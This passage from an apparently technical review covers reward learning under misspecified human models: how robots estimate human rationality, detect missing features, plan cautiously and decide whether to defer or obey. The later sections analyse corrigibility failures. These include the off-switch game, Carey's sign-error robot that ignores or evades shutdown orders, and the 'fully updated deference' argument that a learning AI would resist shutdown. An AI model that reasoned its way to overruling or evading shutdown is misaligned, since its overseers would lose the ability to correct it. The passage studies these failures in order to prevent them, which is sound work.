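Two further tests went less well. In one, people again protected their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their movements happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Others took a short path that ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly inferred a low $\beta$ from their demonstrations. In the other test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the best movement was to drop straight to the table and stay there. Most people lowered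 the cup gradually, which looked like poor performance even though the robot had the right feature. A single demonstration was inconclusive, but from all twelve together the robot inferred the correct weights with a reasonably high $\beta$.

### Learning from a push

People also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The joint update is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from how efficiently the person pushed:

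$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push straight down, so $u$ is close to $u^*$ and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may also move it slightly towards the table, but with a much larger push than that movement needs, so $\hat\beta$ is low.

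The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that its features explain the push, based on earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. It then scales its update to the weights by that probability, so a push that it can't explain hardly changes them.

To calibrate this step, the researchers asked another twelve people to correct one feature each, then varied which features the robot knew. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature being corrected ($p = 0.0017$). Pushes aimed at an unknown feature still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot with a fixed $\beta$ would have learned something false from them.

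A user study with twelve participants tested the method during live learning. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and it either had or lacked the feature that participants had to correct. Each participant worked with one robot that used a fixed $\beta$ and one that estimated $\beta$, without knowing how either worked. The experimenters showed participants the desired movement beforehand so that everyone taught the same thing.

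When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended closer to the desired movement ($p = 0.001$), and its weights shifted less along the way ($p = 0.0025$). When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly on either measure. With only twelve participants, that lack of a difference is weak evidence that estimating $\beta$ does no harm when the features are right. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes from the robot that estimated $\beta$ ($p = 0.0046$), but no significant difference in how well it completed the task. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, so at best it avoids learning something else.

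### The indifferent person again

The indifferent person who chose A 55 times and B 45 times led a learner with two candidates and $\beta$ fixed at about 1.39 to odds of about a million to one. If the learner fits $\beta$ to the answers instead, the best value is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2, which predicts A 55% of the time. Each surplus answer then multiplies the odds by only 1.2 instead of 4.

| Treatment of $\beta$ | Odds in favour of "prefers A" | Entropy |
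|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.39 | About a million to 1 | 0.00002 bits |
| Fitted to the answers | About 7 to 1 | 0.53 bits |
| Joint belief over nine values from 0.01 to 100 | About 2 to 1 | 0.90 bits |

The joint belief is the broadest because it also gives weight to values of $\beta$ near zero, where the answers carry almost no information.

Fitting $\beta$ prevents the odds from growing with the number of answers, whereas tempering with a fixed power only delayed this learner's false certainty. The typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of answers, and the fitted $\beta$ shrinks at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. The learner has about a 13% chance of being at least 99% sure of a preference that doesn't exist, whether it has seen 100 answers or 10,000. With $\beta$ fixed at 1.39, that chance was 76% after 100 answers and 98% after 10,000. When the learner does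 go wrong after 100 answers, the fitted $\beta$ is usually between 0.3 and 0.5, which is low enough to serve as a warning.

Fitting $\beta$ also helps the coffee robot that wrongly assumes the person could hold the cup level. With $\beta = 1$, one slight tilt led it to give pour a probability of 92%. A slight tilt is much worse than a level cup under upright, and worse than a flip under pour, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is 0 under both candidates. The belief therefore stays at 50–50, and the robot raises a flag. More demonstrations from the same person don't change this.

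The flag doesn't show what is wrong, however. This robot's candidates include the right reward function, but its choice set is wrong, so looking for a missing feature wouldn't help. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the hypothesis space from an error in the human model.

Some errors don't lower $\beta$. The short-sighted walker who always goes to the nearby reward behaves exactly like someone who knows that the distant reward is worthless, so the robot would infer a high $\beta$ and the wrong reward.

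Bobu and colleagues consider flexible hypothesis spaces the biggest limitation. With enough features, some set of weights will make almost any single movement look deliberate, if perhaps slightly noisy, so the robot won't detect that a feature is missing. The robot can also mistake noise for a missing feature, as it did with the people who lowered the cup gradually. The researchers propose using a large and varied set of demonstrations, since one wrong candidate is unlikely to explain them all. Their experiments used only a few features and a simple movement task, so they don't show how much data a more flexible robot would need.

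### Other ways to check the model

A robot can notice immediately when a person does something that its model treats as impossible. If the coffee robot assumes a perfectly rational person, a slight tilt rules out pour and a flip rules out upright. After one of each, no candidates remain, and Bayes' theorem gives zero divided by zero. An action outside the assumed choice set, such as putting the cup down, also has zero probability under every candidate. This check detects contradictions and options missing from the choice set, but not options that the robot wrongly assumes the person has. Under perfect rationality, a single slip of the hand can trigger it. With softmax at a finite $\beta$, it is nearly useless because every listed option has some probability.

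Predicting held-out choices is a more widely useful test. The learner with two candidates fails it on the indifferent person, because its average log score of 1.32 bits is worse than the 1 bit it would get by tossing a coin. A learner that does worse than a coin toss has a faulty model. Doing better proves much less, because a person's consistent mistakes are as easy to predict as their preferences. Predicting new choices in a different situation, as Steinhardt recommended, is a stronger test. For example, the coffee robot's designer could check the learner's predictions after giving the person a better way to hold the cup.

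A posterior predictive check reuses the original evidence. The learner draws a reward function from its belief, simulates a set of answers and compares them with the real ones. For the indifferent person, the simulated sets contain 80 A answers, give or take 4. Fewer than one set in ten million would have 55 or fewer, so the model clearly fails the check.

Gelman and Shalizi treat this kind of check as central to Bayesian work, and they illustrate it with their own study of American voters. Their first model let support for the Republican candidate differ between states but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut.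 They never calculated the probability that any of their models was true. Such probabilities rank the models against each other, and Gelman and Shalizi argue that ranking can't expose a fault that all the models share.

The result of a predictive check depends on which aspect of the data the designer compares. For example, the person who records each morning's answer ten times gives 60 A answers and 40 B answers over ten days. A model that treats the answers as independent, with a 60% chance of A, matches these totals exactly. But it predicts about 48 switches between A and B in 100 answers, and this person can't switch more than nine times in ten days. The designer would miss this problem by counting only A answers, but would find it by counting switches. Predictive checks can't distinguish a preference from a habit that predicts the same behaviour, whichever aspect the designer compares.

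The designer can also compare the model with a richer one. Adding "indifferent" to the two candidates makes the 55–45 result about three million times more probable overall, which strongly suggests that the shorter list was missing something. Jewson describes a related method, sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes the model slightly and checks whether the conclusion changes. In the coffee example, adding "hold it level" to the choice set lowers the belief in upright from 73% to 8%, so the designer should find out whether the person can do that before trusting either number. Jewson notes that trying whatever alternatives come to mind is unsystematic, and that models with different parameters are hard to compare except by their predictions. A richer model also can't reveal a concern its designer never thought to include, and a more flexible model can fit noise more easily.

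### Ignoring, asking or adding a feature

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the right response to a correction the robot can't explain depends on the robot's job. A robot that works close to a person while doing its own task might ignore it and carry on. A robot that shares a task with someone should probably stop and ask what they meant. Ignoring the correction protects the weights the robot has already learned, but the person still doesn't get what they wanted and may have to push again.

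The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* names the features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations of them. To find these features, a language model first removes those that a typical person would consider irrelevant. The robot then compares each remaining feature's variance in the human demonstrations with its variance in simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore it, because people who attend to a feature should keep it fairly constant. When the robot learns from the demonstrations it requested, it gives the neglected feature a high $\beta$ in those and a low $\beta$ in the original ones.

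Twelve people tested this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. Much of the benefit seems to come from the separate values of $\beta$. When all three conditions used these values, the differences were no longer significant, although a robot that hasn't named a feature has no good reason to assume that people attended to it. The study also didn't test detection, because the experimenters made sure the robot always named the right feature. A person who tilts the cup by the same amount every time because they can't hold it level would probably escape detection, since the cup's angle would hardly vary.

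*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies how a robot can ask about preferences to resolve features it has already identified as unclear. The paper still assumes that these features are on the robot's list.

If the feature is missing, the robot has to add it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot switches from learning weights to learning a new feature when its estimate of $\beta$ is low. The person then provides "feature traces", movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. The robot trains a neural network to output a value that falls steadily along each trace.

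A single push on the robot changes many features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses this by having the person move an object instead. The robot's movement stays the same, so the correction must concern that object.

A person can identify a missing feature more directly by describing it in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and types a correction, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model judges whether the robot's current features cover the complaint and, if they don't, writes code for a new feature. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. The method doesn't depend on a low $\beta$ to detect a missing feature, but it needs someone who notices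 the problem and can describe it.

In seven simulated navigation problems, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm and rated the full method significantly better at understanding their intent than the method that only added features ($p = 0.006$). The experimenters had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, most of which were common sense. According to the paper, the language model does less well with personal or unusual preferences. If it wrongly removes a feature that a person with such preferences cares about, the robot can't learn about that feature again until someone notices and complains.

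## How confidence governs caution, questions and deference

After one slight tilt, the coffee robot is 73% sure that the person wants the cup upright. It can act on that belief, choose a safer plan, ask a question or leave the decision to the person. To compare these options, it uses its belief to estimate how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. An overconfident robot will therefore take fewer precautions than the evidence calls for.

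### Planning for the worse cases

A robot that plans for the average of its candidate reward functions ignores how widely they disagree. Risk-averse planning takes the spread into account. One simple method subtracts a multiple $k$ of the belief's standard deviation from the average reward of each state before the robot plans:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(s) = \mu(s) - k\,\sigma(s)$$

In their 2026 work on variational methods, Bajgar and colleagues try this in a small grid world. A robot starts in the bottom right corner and the goal is in the top right. It knows the reward of every tile except the one in between, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which would make sense whether or not that tile is worth crossing. When the robot plans for the average reward, crossing the tile is worth 8.0 and going round it 5.2, so it crosses. When it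 subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, so it goes round.

The 5.3 subtracted is proportional to the width of the belief. If the belief were half as wide, crossing the tile would be worth about 5.3, slightly more than the detour, so the cautious robot would cross it.

Errors in width can be much larger than that. In another small world, Chan and van der Schaar's method gave five of the nine rewards a standard deviation below 0.2, compared with 40 to 64 under a near-exact belief. Subtracting two standard deviations would lower those rewards by less than 0.4 instead of by 80 or more.

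Bajgar and colleagues also tested cautious policies on the 100 random grid worlds described earlier, where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. Each cautious policy maximises the average return in the worst 10% of cases under its own method's belief. The last two columns evaluate every policy under ValueWalk's near-exact belief.

| Method that formed the belief | What the policy maximises | Return under the true reward | Average return | Average in the worst 10% of cases |
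|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (near exact) | Average | 75 | 112 | 60 |
| ValueWalk (near exact) | Worst 10% | 76 | 108 | 62 |
| Bajgar and colleagues' variational method | Average | 71 | 106 | 49 |
| Bajgar and colleagues' variational method | Worst 10% | 67 | 90 | 50 |
| Chan and van der Schaar's method | Average | −22 | 5 | −86 |
| Chan and van der Schaar's method | Worst 10% | 37 | 27 | 14 |

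With the two better beliefs, caution improved the worst cases by only a point or two, which is within the margin of error, and it lowered the average return. It helped the overconfident method far more, but the resulting policy still did much worse in bad cases than a policy that ignored risk and used a good belief. (The paper states that caution lowered the average return for all methods, but its own figures show a rise from 5 to 27 for this one.)

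Caution does not help when the belief is narrow and centred on the wrong reward. The coffee robot that wrongly assumes the person could have held the cup level gives pour a probability of 92% after one slight tilt and 99.3% after two. If its designer forbids any action whose 95% value-at-risk is above zero, the robot cannot pour after the first tilt but can after the second.

### What the person's decision is worth

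A robot can also propose an action and let the person decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this choice in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. The robot doesn't know its action's value to the person, $U$. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by waiting for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational person who knows $U$ allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the robot off when $U$ is negative. Deferring therefore earns whichever is larger, $U$ or 0, and on average it is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. Acting immediately is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$. For every possible value of $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so

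$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

The left side is the gain from deferring over the better of the two alternatives. It can't be negative, so a robot that only wants to maximise the person's reward has no reason to prevent the person from switching it off. The size of the gain depends on the robot's belief:

| Possible values of $U$ | Probabilities | Entropy | Acting | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
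|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −10 | 60% and 40% | 0.97 bits | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| +10 or −10 | 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| +10 or −1,000 | 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits | −0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| +10 or +1 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 bit | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Asking usually takes at least some of the person's time. If an interruption subtracts 0.5 from the gain, the robot in the first row should still ask, but the robot in the second shouldn't. Suppose the evidence supports 60% confidence but an overconfident robot is 99% confident. It calculates that asking would gain only 0.1, which is less than 0.5, so it acts without asking. The true gain from asking is 4, so after subtracting 0.5 for the interruption, the person is worse off by 3.5 on average.

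The third row has the same entropy as the second but almost a hundred times the gain, because the unlikely outcome is much worse. In the last row, the robot is as uncertain as it can be between two values, but the person would allow the action either way, so deferring gains nothing.

### Doubt that can't change the decision

Uncertainty about what people want gives a robot a reason to act carefully, wait or ask only if it expects to learn more. If it expects no further evidence, it plans for the average of its candidate reward functions, exactly as it would if that average were the only reward function it had. Expected information gain is therefore a better guide to the robot's behaviour than entropy.

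Even information gain isn't enough to make a robot defer. In the last row of the table, learning the value of $U$ would give the robot a full bit of information but wouldn't change its plan, as with the earlier choice between $R$ and $2R$. A designer who wants a robot to defer therefore has to make it uncertain about whether its plans are good or bad, not just about how good they are.

### When the person can be wrong

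The off-switch result assumes that the person knows $U$ and never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, that $U$ is either +10 or −10, and that the robot gives +10 a probability $p$ above one half. Then

$$\text{deferring} = 10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p - e), \qquad \text{acting} = 10(2p - 1)$$

Deferring is better only when the person's error rate, $e$, is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong, $1 - p$. A robot that is 60% sure will defer to someone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If that 99% confidence is unjustified, the robot will overrule people who know better.

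The coffee robot reaches this point quickly. Suppose carrying the cup upright is worth 1 to a person who wants that and −1 to a person who wants the coffee poured, and stopping is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the person makes the wrong decision 27% of the time. After one slight tilt, the robot's chance of being wrong is also 27%, so acting and deferring are both worth 0.46. After two tilts, it is 88% sure. If the person then tells it to stop, the order offsets the evidence from one tilt and the robot's belief falls to 73%, so a robot that is free to ignore the order will carry on.

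A wrong value of $\beta$ makes no difference here. A robot that assumes $\beta = 5$ is 99.3% sure after one tilt, but it also expects the person to be wrong only 0.7% of the time, so acting and deferring are again equally good. But counting the same evidence several times does matter, because the robot that records one slight tilt as ten demonstrations would need more than ten orders to stop before it obeyed.

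The result also depends on what the person and the robot each know. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports that Garber and colleagues studied a version of the game in which each sees only part of the situation. In that version, giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot *less* willing to wait, because the decision to wait also gives the person information.

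### Obedience when the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot treats each order as evidence about the reward function and takes the action it considers best. The paper measures the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys.

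If a robot's model and prior are correct and it plans for the average of its belief, then on average it serves the person at least as well as a robot that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it eventually follows orders only when they are the best available. Its advantage over strict obedience is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, although it takes longer to learn from them.

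Milli and colleagues tested what happens when a robot's model of human preferences is wrong by simulating people with random preferences over ten features. Their robot acted on the single most likely reward function instead of averaging over its belief. When the robot's model lacked some of the features, it obeyed less often than it should have, and in some cases it earned less reward than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still earned more than the always-obedient robot.

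A robot with too few features often can't find any weights that make following a person's order the best action. For example, the person might send a coffee robot the long way round because the floor is wet. If the robot has no feature for wet floors, it treats the order as a mistake and takes the short way. With more features, it is more likely to find a reward function that explains the order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model. However, a flexible model also makes it harder to notice that a feature is missing, as Bobu and colleagues found with situational confidence.

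The effect of a wrong $\beta$ depends on how the robot uses its evidence. (The paper defines $\beta$ the other way round, with 0 for a perfectly rational person.) A robot can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the reward scale from orders. If it picks the reward function that best fits the evidence, it compensates for a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling its estimate, and its actions stay the same. A robot that averages over a belief can't compensate, because $\beta$ also determines how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior. Suppose the coffee robot begins with a probability of 90% on pour and sees one slight tilt. Upright fits the tilt better than pour does whether $\beta$ is 1 or 5. But with $\beta = 1$, the probability of upright rises only to 23% and the robot pours, while with $\beta = 5$, it rises to 94% and the robot keeps the cup level.

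This robustness requires a hypothesis space that contains every rescaled version of each reward function, which the robot that chose "slightly prefers pouring" lacked.

Milli and colleagues use another property of the most likely reward function to detect missing features. After a single order, there is nearly always some reward function under which that order is the best action, and scaling that function up can make the order arbitrarily probable. So if the features are right, the robot should agree with almost any first order. Their robot always obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, calculates what it would have done if that had been the only order it had received. If it would have disobeyed more than a small fraction of them, it concludes that its features are wrong and obeys permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

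In the simulations, this robot earned more than the original one when features were missing and did as well when they weren't. The method needs no outside information about what the person wants. But it relies on the single most likely reward function, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple test for a robot that averages over a belief. The robot also stops testing after ten orders, so it would miss a feature that only starts to matter later.

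### A shutdown order that carries no information

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programming error removes the robot's reason to accept shutdown. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The person knows the value of $\theta$, and the robot begins by treating the two values as equally likely.

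In 10% of cases, the robot has a sign error and values the risky path at $2 + 52\theta$. It is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it thinks the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, both of which are better than the safe path or shutdown. As in the +10 or +1 case, no order from the person can change its decision. Since its model allows for occasional random orders, it can interpret an order to stop as one of those.

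The sign error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5, while all the other cases together can add at most 1.45. So the person would be better off without the robot, however they choose their orders. The numbers are invented, and with a loss below 29 the robot could still be worth having. The example shows that uncertainty about the reward doesn't guarantee deference, but not how often deference fails.

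Carey then tries several repairs:

| Change to the robot | What the faulty robot does | Can the person expect to benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a shutdown option that the robot may choose | Ignores the order | No |
| Force the robot to obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the order works | Avoids that place | No |
| Also give a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, but so does a robot with no fault | No, the average is 0 |
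| Instead, pay the robot on shutdown what it would have earned otherwise | Accepts shutdown if avoiding it costs slightly more, avoids it if that earns slightly more | Only in the first case |

Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, though the paper doesn't work through a case. Suppose an action is worth −10 to the person, but the robot considers only +10 and +1 possible. With $\beta = 1$, a person would order a stop 27% of the time if the action were worth +1, and about 0.005% of the time if it were worth +10. One order to stop therefore multiplies the odds of +1 over +10 by about 5,900. The robot becomes nearly certain that the action is worth +1, but it still goes ahead because that value is positive, and a hundred more orders wouldn't stop it. If the robot also inferred $\beta$, the repeated orders would drive its estimate of $\beta$ towards zero, which would at least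 serve as a warning.

The off-switch result avoids these cases by assuming that the robot's belief is correct. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for when such assumptions fail, so it should depend on as few of them as possible. One small, checked component would be a better basis than a complete prior and reward function that must both be error-free. Carey also objects that a test for one kind of error, such as the check on the first ten orders, leaves the robot just as unresponsive when it has another kind.

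### A person whose actions can't correct the robot

A robot can become impossible to correct even when its candidate goals include the right one and the person never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already in place and two remain. Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top.

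The person wants A and places a block at the side. The robot assumes the person acts as if they were alone. Someone who wants A would always choose the side, and someone who wants B would choose it half the time, since either block could come first. The observation therefore doubles the odds of A. If the robot's prior for A was 20%, its belief in A rises only to 33%, so it places its own block on top and completes B. If the person had placed their block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of B and completed it with a block at the side.

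In general, if the prior for A is $b$, the robot's belief after seeing a block at the side can't exceed

$$\frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

however rational it assumes the person to be. When $b$ is below one third, this limit is below one half, and the person has no move that leads to A.

The error comes from the human model, which doesn't allow for a person who wants to tell the robot something. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person predicts how a simple robot would respond to each move and chooses accordingly. A person who wants B now does better to put a block on top, because the simple robot is then more likely to respond correctly. A block at the side is therefore evidence that the person wants A. As the person's assumed rationality grows without limit, the robot's belief in A approaches 100% whatever its prior was.

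They prove that this one extra round of reasoning produces the best possible teamwork under two main conditions: each goal has its own distinguishing move, and making that move leaves the person no worse off. The proof also takes the limit of perfect rationality on both sides, which matters a good deal in practice. With a prior of 20% for A and the paper's standard setting for the simple robot, their formulas give a belief in A of 71% after a block at the side if the person's $\beta$ is 5. If $\beta$ is 1, the belief reaches only 31% and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

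The robot could also mistake an ordinary move for a signal. A person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will place the first block at the side half the time, and a robot that expects signals will then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more to what the person does. A person who wants B can still get it by placing a block on top, whereas a person who wanted A had no way to get it from the simpler robot. Their tests use calculated behaviour in the block task, so they don't show how often real people would send the expected signals.

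### Fully updated deference

Even with a correct model, the robot gains less from deferring as it learns. Deferring to a person who never errs would raise the coffee robot's expected reward by the amount of its expected regret, which falls from 0.27 after one slight tilt to 0.05 after three. However many questions it asks, the robot also can't expect to learn more bits in total than the entropy of its initial belief.

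This is the starting point of an argument about "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which favours AI systems that are uncertain about human preferences. The argument has six steps:

1. An AI that is unsure what people want will accept shutdown if it expects people to do better without it than it would do by acting on its current guess.
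2. It expects this only if it believes that people's behaviour reflects what they want.
3. If their behaviour reflects what they want, the AI can learn from it.
4. A capable AI expects to do better than people once it has learned, so it would rather stay on and learn than accept shutdown.
5. After it has learned everything it can, it plans for the average of whatever candidates remain, as if it had a fixed reward function.
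6. If that function differs from what people want, people will try to switch the AI off and the AI will have a reason to resist.

Suppose an AI has three equally likely candidate reward functions, and each has a plan worth 10 if that candidate is right and 0 otherwise. Acting now is worth about 3.3 on average. If people acting alone would achieve 6, the AI prefers shutdown to acting now. But if it can stay on and learn which candidate is right before acting, it expects 10, so it will resist shutdown unless learning reduces that value by more than 4.

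A designer might try to block the third step by making the AI believe that it can't learn from people's behaviour. That also removes the second step, and so removes the AI's reason to think that people would do better without the AI.

One reply is that the first five steps are harmless. If the candidates include what people want, and the AI learns correctly from the evidence, then it is right to believe that people would be better off if it stayed on. It would not be corrigible (open to correction and shutdown), but it would do what people want. Harm arises only in the sixth step, and only if the prior excludes the truth or the human model leads the AI to a false belief. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is caused by misspecification rather than by more learning.

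People who find the argument persuasive can accept that reply and still reach their conclusion. They want AI systems to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can write a prior and a human model that lead to the right answer in the end. If uncertainty produces deference only while the prior and human model are good enough, it offers no protection when they aren't. The paperclip example in Astral Codex Ten illustrates this. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is, so it has good reason to ask about colours but no reason to ask whether anyone wants the paperclips.

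The reply seems right about where the harm comes from, and Carey's sign error supports the remaining worry, since the faulty robot ignored the person without having learned anything first. How much this matters depends partly on how long the learning lasts and how accurate the final belief has to be. Uncertainty could be useful for years if an AI still has a lot to learn. A household robot doesn't need to discover the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly and doesn't become certain of something harmful. Designers could also let a less capable system do the learning first and inspect what it has inferred before giving those preferences to a more powerful one.

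### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Nayebi proposes to make deference a goal in itself. The AI scores each course of action on five separate measures, in order of priority: whether it waits for the person's decision, whether it keeps the off switch working, whether it tells the truth, whether it avoids irreversible effects, and how well it does the task. It then maximises a weighted sum,

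$$U_A = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

with weights far enough apart that the lower priorities can't outvote the higher ones. The first measure is +1 if the AI waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off, so waiting gains $2\alpha_1$. The task reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$. One of the paper's conditions is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

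which ensures that no combination of truthfulness, caution and task reward can make up for a failure to wait. If the task reward lies between −10 and 10 with a weight of 1, and truthfulness and caution have weights of 22 and 21, the weight on deference must be above 42.5.

Nayebi proves that an AI with suitable weights always waits for the person's decision in a one-round off-switch game, whatever it believes about the task. An AI that is 99% sure of its plan waits just as one that is 60% sure does, whether or not the 99% is justified. The guarantee holds even if the person is irrational, and regardless of whether the AI or the person has more information. Nayebi extends it to longer tasks and to AI systems that create copies of themselves.

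The weakness moves to the measures themselves, which the AI may have to learn from data. In the one-round game, the probability that the AI fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon_{\text{control}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{control}}$ is how far the AI's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its learned score across all possible situations. That second quantity is hard to keep small, because a single unfamiliar situation with a badly wrong score is enough to make it large. Nayebi acknowledges that gathering data that covers enough situations, and learning measures that carry over to new ones, remains to be solved.

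Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are independent properties, so an AI can satisfy every condition for accepting correction and still leave people worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that switching the AI off does no harm on average and that the person always switches it off when the proposed action looks worse than stopping. A coffee robot built to accept correction would wait for permission however sure it was, but it would also follow a route that tipped the coffee over a laptop if the person absent-mindedly approved it.

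## Uncertainty estimates in reward models for language models

Chatbot developers face the coffee robot's problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

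The human model here is the softmax rule with two options and $\beta = 1$, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that someone prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for the prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Training adjusts the network weights to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the answer the person chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the model gives a 73% probability that the person would choose it, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%.

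This procedure ends with one set of weights, so each answer gets one score and no error bar. The 73% describes how often people would choose the answer if the scores were right, not how uncertain the scores are. Other sets of weights can fit the same choices equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same comparisons of summaries. The models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models built on separately pretrained networks scored the same 16 summaries, they gave different summaries the highest score more than half the time.

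### Disagreement among people and ignorance in the model

A reward model's predictions, like the coffee robot's, combine uncertainty about what people prefer with noise in their choices. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with the formula for expected information gain. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and on average they predict a 50% chance that a person will choose a particular answer, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If both models predict 50%, all of it comes from noise. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, noise accounts for 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 come from not knowing which model is right.

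The Bradley–Terry model treats each answer's reward as a fixed number and attributes all disagreement to randomness in the final choice. It therefore gives two answers equal scores whether everyone is indifferent between them or people are evenly split and feel strongly. Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for each answer. That variance describes noise in the labels, so more data doesn't make it disappear. Penalizing it lowers the scores of controversial answers, which are not necessarily the answers whose reward estimates are least reliable.

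### Ways to estimate the model's ignorance

Nobody can calculate an exact belief over billions of network weights, so researchers approximate part of it.

| Method | What varies | What it approximates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Several separately trained networks | A handful of plausible networks, not drawn in proportion to their probability | Several complete training runs |
| Ensemble of heads | Small networks on top of one frozen language model | Doubt about how to score fixed features | One pass through the language model for each answer |
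| Ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Small adjustments to every layer | Doubt about the features as well, within a limited set of changes | One pass per adapter |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Features that the computer omits at random | A rough belief around one trained network | One training run and repeated scoring |
| Bayesian last layer | The weights of the final linear layer | A bell curve around the best fit, with fixed features | One pass and a matrix calculation |
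| Variational model | Distributions fitted during training | The closest member of a chosen family | One training run and extra settings to tune |

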